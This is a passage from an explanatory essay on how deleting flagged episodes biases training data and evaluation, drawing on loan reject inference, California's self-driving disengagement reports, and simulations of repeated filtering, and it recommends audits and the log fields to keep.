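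If every decision-maker agrees about some kind of case, there are no differences between them to use. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections for selection bias often fail with selective labels, even when the record contains everything relevant. They propose using the experts' agreement to fill in some of the missing labels. For example, if every safety driver stops the car in a certain situation, developers could label that situation dangerous, though the label would repeat any mistake that all the drivers share.

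### Rejected loan applicants

Lenders have worked on this problem for decades under the name reject inference, which means estimating whether rejected applicants would have repaid. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses unusually good data to check such estimates. Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain, had approved 1,967 applications at random, including ones it would normally have refused. Of these loans, 66% went bad, compared with 39% of the loans it had approved normally.

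The researchers used the random loans to see how well other tests predicted a scoring model's real performance. The table gives the typical prediction error for two measures. The first, the ranking score, is the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen repayer. The second is the share of bad loans among the applicants the model would accept.

| Test data | Error in the ranking score | Error in the share of bad loans |
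|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants only | 0.123 | 3.6 points |
| Accepted applicants, reweighted | 0.128 | 3.2 points |
| Accepted and rejected applicants, with simulated outcomes | 0.011 | 1.3 points |

The method in the last row keeps the rejected applicants in the test. It estimates each one's chance of default with an earlier scoring model, uses that chance to draw an outcome at random, evaluates the new model, and repeats this many times. An applicant with a 70% risk counts as a defaulter in about 70% of the repetitions. These results come from one lender, but they agree with the researchers' simulations. The method requires a list of the rejected applicants and their characteristics. A team that deletes flagged episodes without logging them would not have the equivalent records.

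Filling in the missing outcomes helped less in training. The best method lowered the share of bad loans from 23.9% to 22.1%. Labelling every rejected applicant as a defaulter raised the share to 31.4%, which suggests it is risky to assume that every flagged episode would have ended in disaster.

### California's disengagement reports

The number of takeovers in a road test depends on when safety drivers choose to intervene, as well as on how safe the car is. Suppose two companies test identical cars for 100,000 miles each, and each car gets into 50 risky situations. The first company's drivers take over in 40 of these and in 160 harmless situations, or once every 500 miles. The second company's drivers take over in 20 risky situations and no harmless ones, or once every 5,000 miles. The second car looks ten times safer, even though its drivers left it to handle 30 risky situations alone,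 compared with 10 for the first.

California's disengagement reports had this weakness. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) calls disengagements a "messy statistic" because teams report different things. People still used the figures as a safety score. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, criticised the self-driving company Nuro because its average fell from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025. Worse software could explain the fall, but so could harder routes or more cautious safety drivers. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) notes that the state did not design the reports for comparing companies. The reports also left out all driving under deployment permits.

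On 28 April 2026 the state adopted rules that end these reports. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies must instead report:

- system failures after which a test driver took over
- driverless cars that get stuck in a traffic lane and need a human to drive or retrieve them
- hard braking during testing, if the car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and loses at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of 35 miles per hour or more
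- the total number of miles driven

Companies must also report crashes under both testing and deployment permits.

The new measures still depend on a safety driver's habits, though less than before. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* defines a system failure as a malfunction that keeps the system from driving reliably, and counts hard braking only while the car is driving itself. When the test car held its speed towards the half-hidden cyclist, the human braked, so the rules don't count it as a braking event. A car that misjudges a cyclist has not necessarily malfunctioned either. The takeover might appear in none of the new reports, so the company would have to keep a record of it in its own log.

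### Repeated rounds of filtering

The effects of deletion can build up when each new model learns from the previous model's filtered drives. Suppose every model exactly imitates the retained drives from the previous round and then makes 1,000 drives in the original traffic. Each round multiplies the odds of pushing in by 0.60/0.98, the probability of keeping a drive that pushes in divided by the probability of keeping one that doesn't.

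| Round | Pushes in, as a share of dense drives | Pushes deleted after a stop | Pushes retained | All stops | Apparent risk of pushing in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 50% | 40 | 60 | 50 | 0% |
| First imitator | 38% | 30 | 46 | 41 | 0% |
| Second imitator | 27% | 22 | 33 | 33 | 0% |
| Third imitator | 19% | 15 | 22 | 26 | 0% |

The imitators become safer, with about half as many stops by the third. But the true risk of a push stays at 40%, and the retained data contain no sign of it, because over the four rounds developers keep the 161 pushes that ended well and delete the 107 that ended in a stop. A risk detector retrained on the retained data has no examples of danger to learn from. If that detector also decides when to stop the car, it will never do so, and the flag rate will fall to zero as if the car had become perfectly safe.

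Waiting also makes the loss harder to repair. A team that starts keeping stopped drives in the first round gets 40 examples of a dangerous push per 1,000 drives, but a team that starts with the third imitator gets only 15. Training on all earlier rounds together slows the change, so the second imitator pushes in on 32% of dense drives instead of 27%, but it adds no stopped drives to the training data.

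Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a similar loop for lending. In each of 500 rounds, a model accepted some new applicants, learned only whether those applicants repaid, and retrained on all the loans accepted so far. The model improved as the data grew, but it remained worse than one trained on all applicants. Averaged over 100 simulations, its share of bad loans was 6 percentage points higher. A test on accepted applicants estimated that share at 1.4%, but it was about 21% on a representative sample. The simulated lender still saw defaults among the loans it approved, whereas a team that deletes every stopped drive has no examples of stops in its data.

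### Checks, from cheapest to most expensive

Counting flags by type of situation takes almost no effort. At the junction, the count would show that stops are concentrated in dense traffic and that nearly all of those follow a push. These uneven rates show where deletion changes the data most. They don't show whether the stops were necessary, and they miss any cause that the categories leave out, such as the other car's speed. Rates from small categories are also unreliable. If a type of junction has 20 drives and no stops, its true stop rate could still be as high as 14%, at the 95% confidence level.

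A classifier trained to tell kept episodes from dropped ones can find differences that nobody thought to count. Developers then test it on new examples of both. OpenAI used a related classifier to calculate weights for its images, but here the test score is the result. Given only the traffic and the car's action, the classifier could rank a random dropped drive above a random kept one 88% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. Plain accuracy isn't useful here because always answering "kept" would be right 95% of the time.

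The classifier's input should include only the part of each episode before any flag, cut at the same point in every recording. Otherwise it can identify a dropped drive by its length or by the safety driver's braking. A high score proves that kept and dropped drives differ, but not that the difference harms the model. For example, if developers deleted all drives from one rainy week, the classifier would identify them by the wet road, even though the mix of actions in each situation stayed correct. A score near 50% is only limited evidence against bias, since the cause of the flags may be something the sensors did not record.

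Developers can test for harm more directly by setting aside some flagged episodes before cleaning and having the model predict the risk just before each flag. A model trained on the retained drives would give all 40 stopped pushes a risk of zero. The test also needs unflagged episodes, or a model that always predicts danger would pass. To check whether a predicted 40% is accurate, the test set needs to keep flagged and unflagged episodes in their original proportions, because a correct prediction of 40% would look too low in an equal mix of stopped and completed pushes. The test measures how well a model predicts stops, and stops may reflect a nervous safety driver as well as real danger.

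Reviewing a random sample of flagged episodes helps separate the two. A program should choose the sample before anyone has seen the recordings, so that reviewers cannot favour dramatic cases. If they judge 30 of 100 stops needless, the true share is probably between 22% and 40%. Finding rare dangers takes a larger sample. If one stop in 100 prevented a death, a sample of 100 would contain no such case 37% of the time.

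An audit preserves the recording but cannot show what would have happened without the flag. Monedo's random approvals did show this, but they led to about 1,300 bad loans. A chatbot company could similarly let through a random share of answers that a filter flagged for a minor fault, but nobody should switch off a car's safety stops at random. Where such trials are acceptable, the share of flagged cases let through can start large and shrink over time. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) weighs the expected loss from each trial against its value for later decisions, and finds that in the simplest setting the best rule for accepting cases becomes stricter as outcomes accumulate.

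Training the same model with and without deletion is the most expensive check, and the only one of the five that measures the effect on the model's behaviour. Both versions need the same starting point, objective and number of updates, and the test set must contain flagged episodes. A third version, trained after deleting the same number of episodes at random, shows how much of any difference comes from having less data. Developers also need several runs of each version, because two runs can differ by chance. The comparison does not show which part of the deleted episodes mattered, and its result may not hold for a larger model or longer training. Teams also cannot run it on material they may not lawfully keep.

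### What the log must contain

None of these checks is possible if developers delete the log entry along with the recording. The entry takes up far less space, and it should contain:

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| An identifier for every episode started, including deleted ones | Calculating flag rates |
| The situation at fixed points before any flag | Comparing types of situation and training the classifier |
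| The proposed action, the executed action and who chose it | Separating the machine's behaviour from the human's |
| The time and type of the flag, the version of the rule, and a code for the driver or reviewer | Noticing when the flagging becomes stricter or more lenient |
| Whether developers deleted, truncated or masked the episode | Rebuilding the datasets for paired training |
| Whether the episode entered the audit, and its chance of doing so | Weighting the audit results |
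| The versions of the model and its training data | Following changes from round to round |

The held-out test, the audit and paired training also need some of the flagged recordings themselves. When a team has to destroy a recording, it can often still keep the flag's category, the version of the rule that raised it and a coarse description of the situation. For a text filter, the team might keep a document's topic, language and length but none of its words. Developers would still have to check that these details do not identify anyone.
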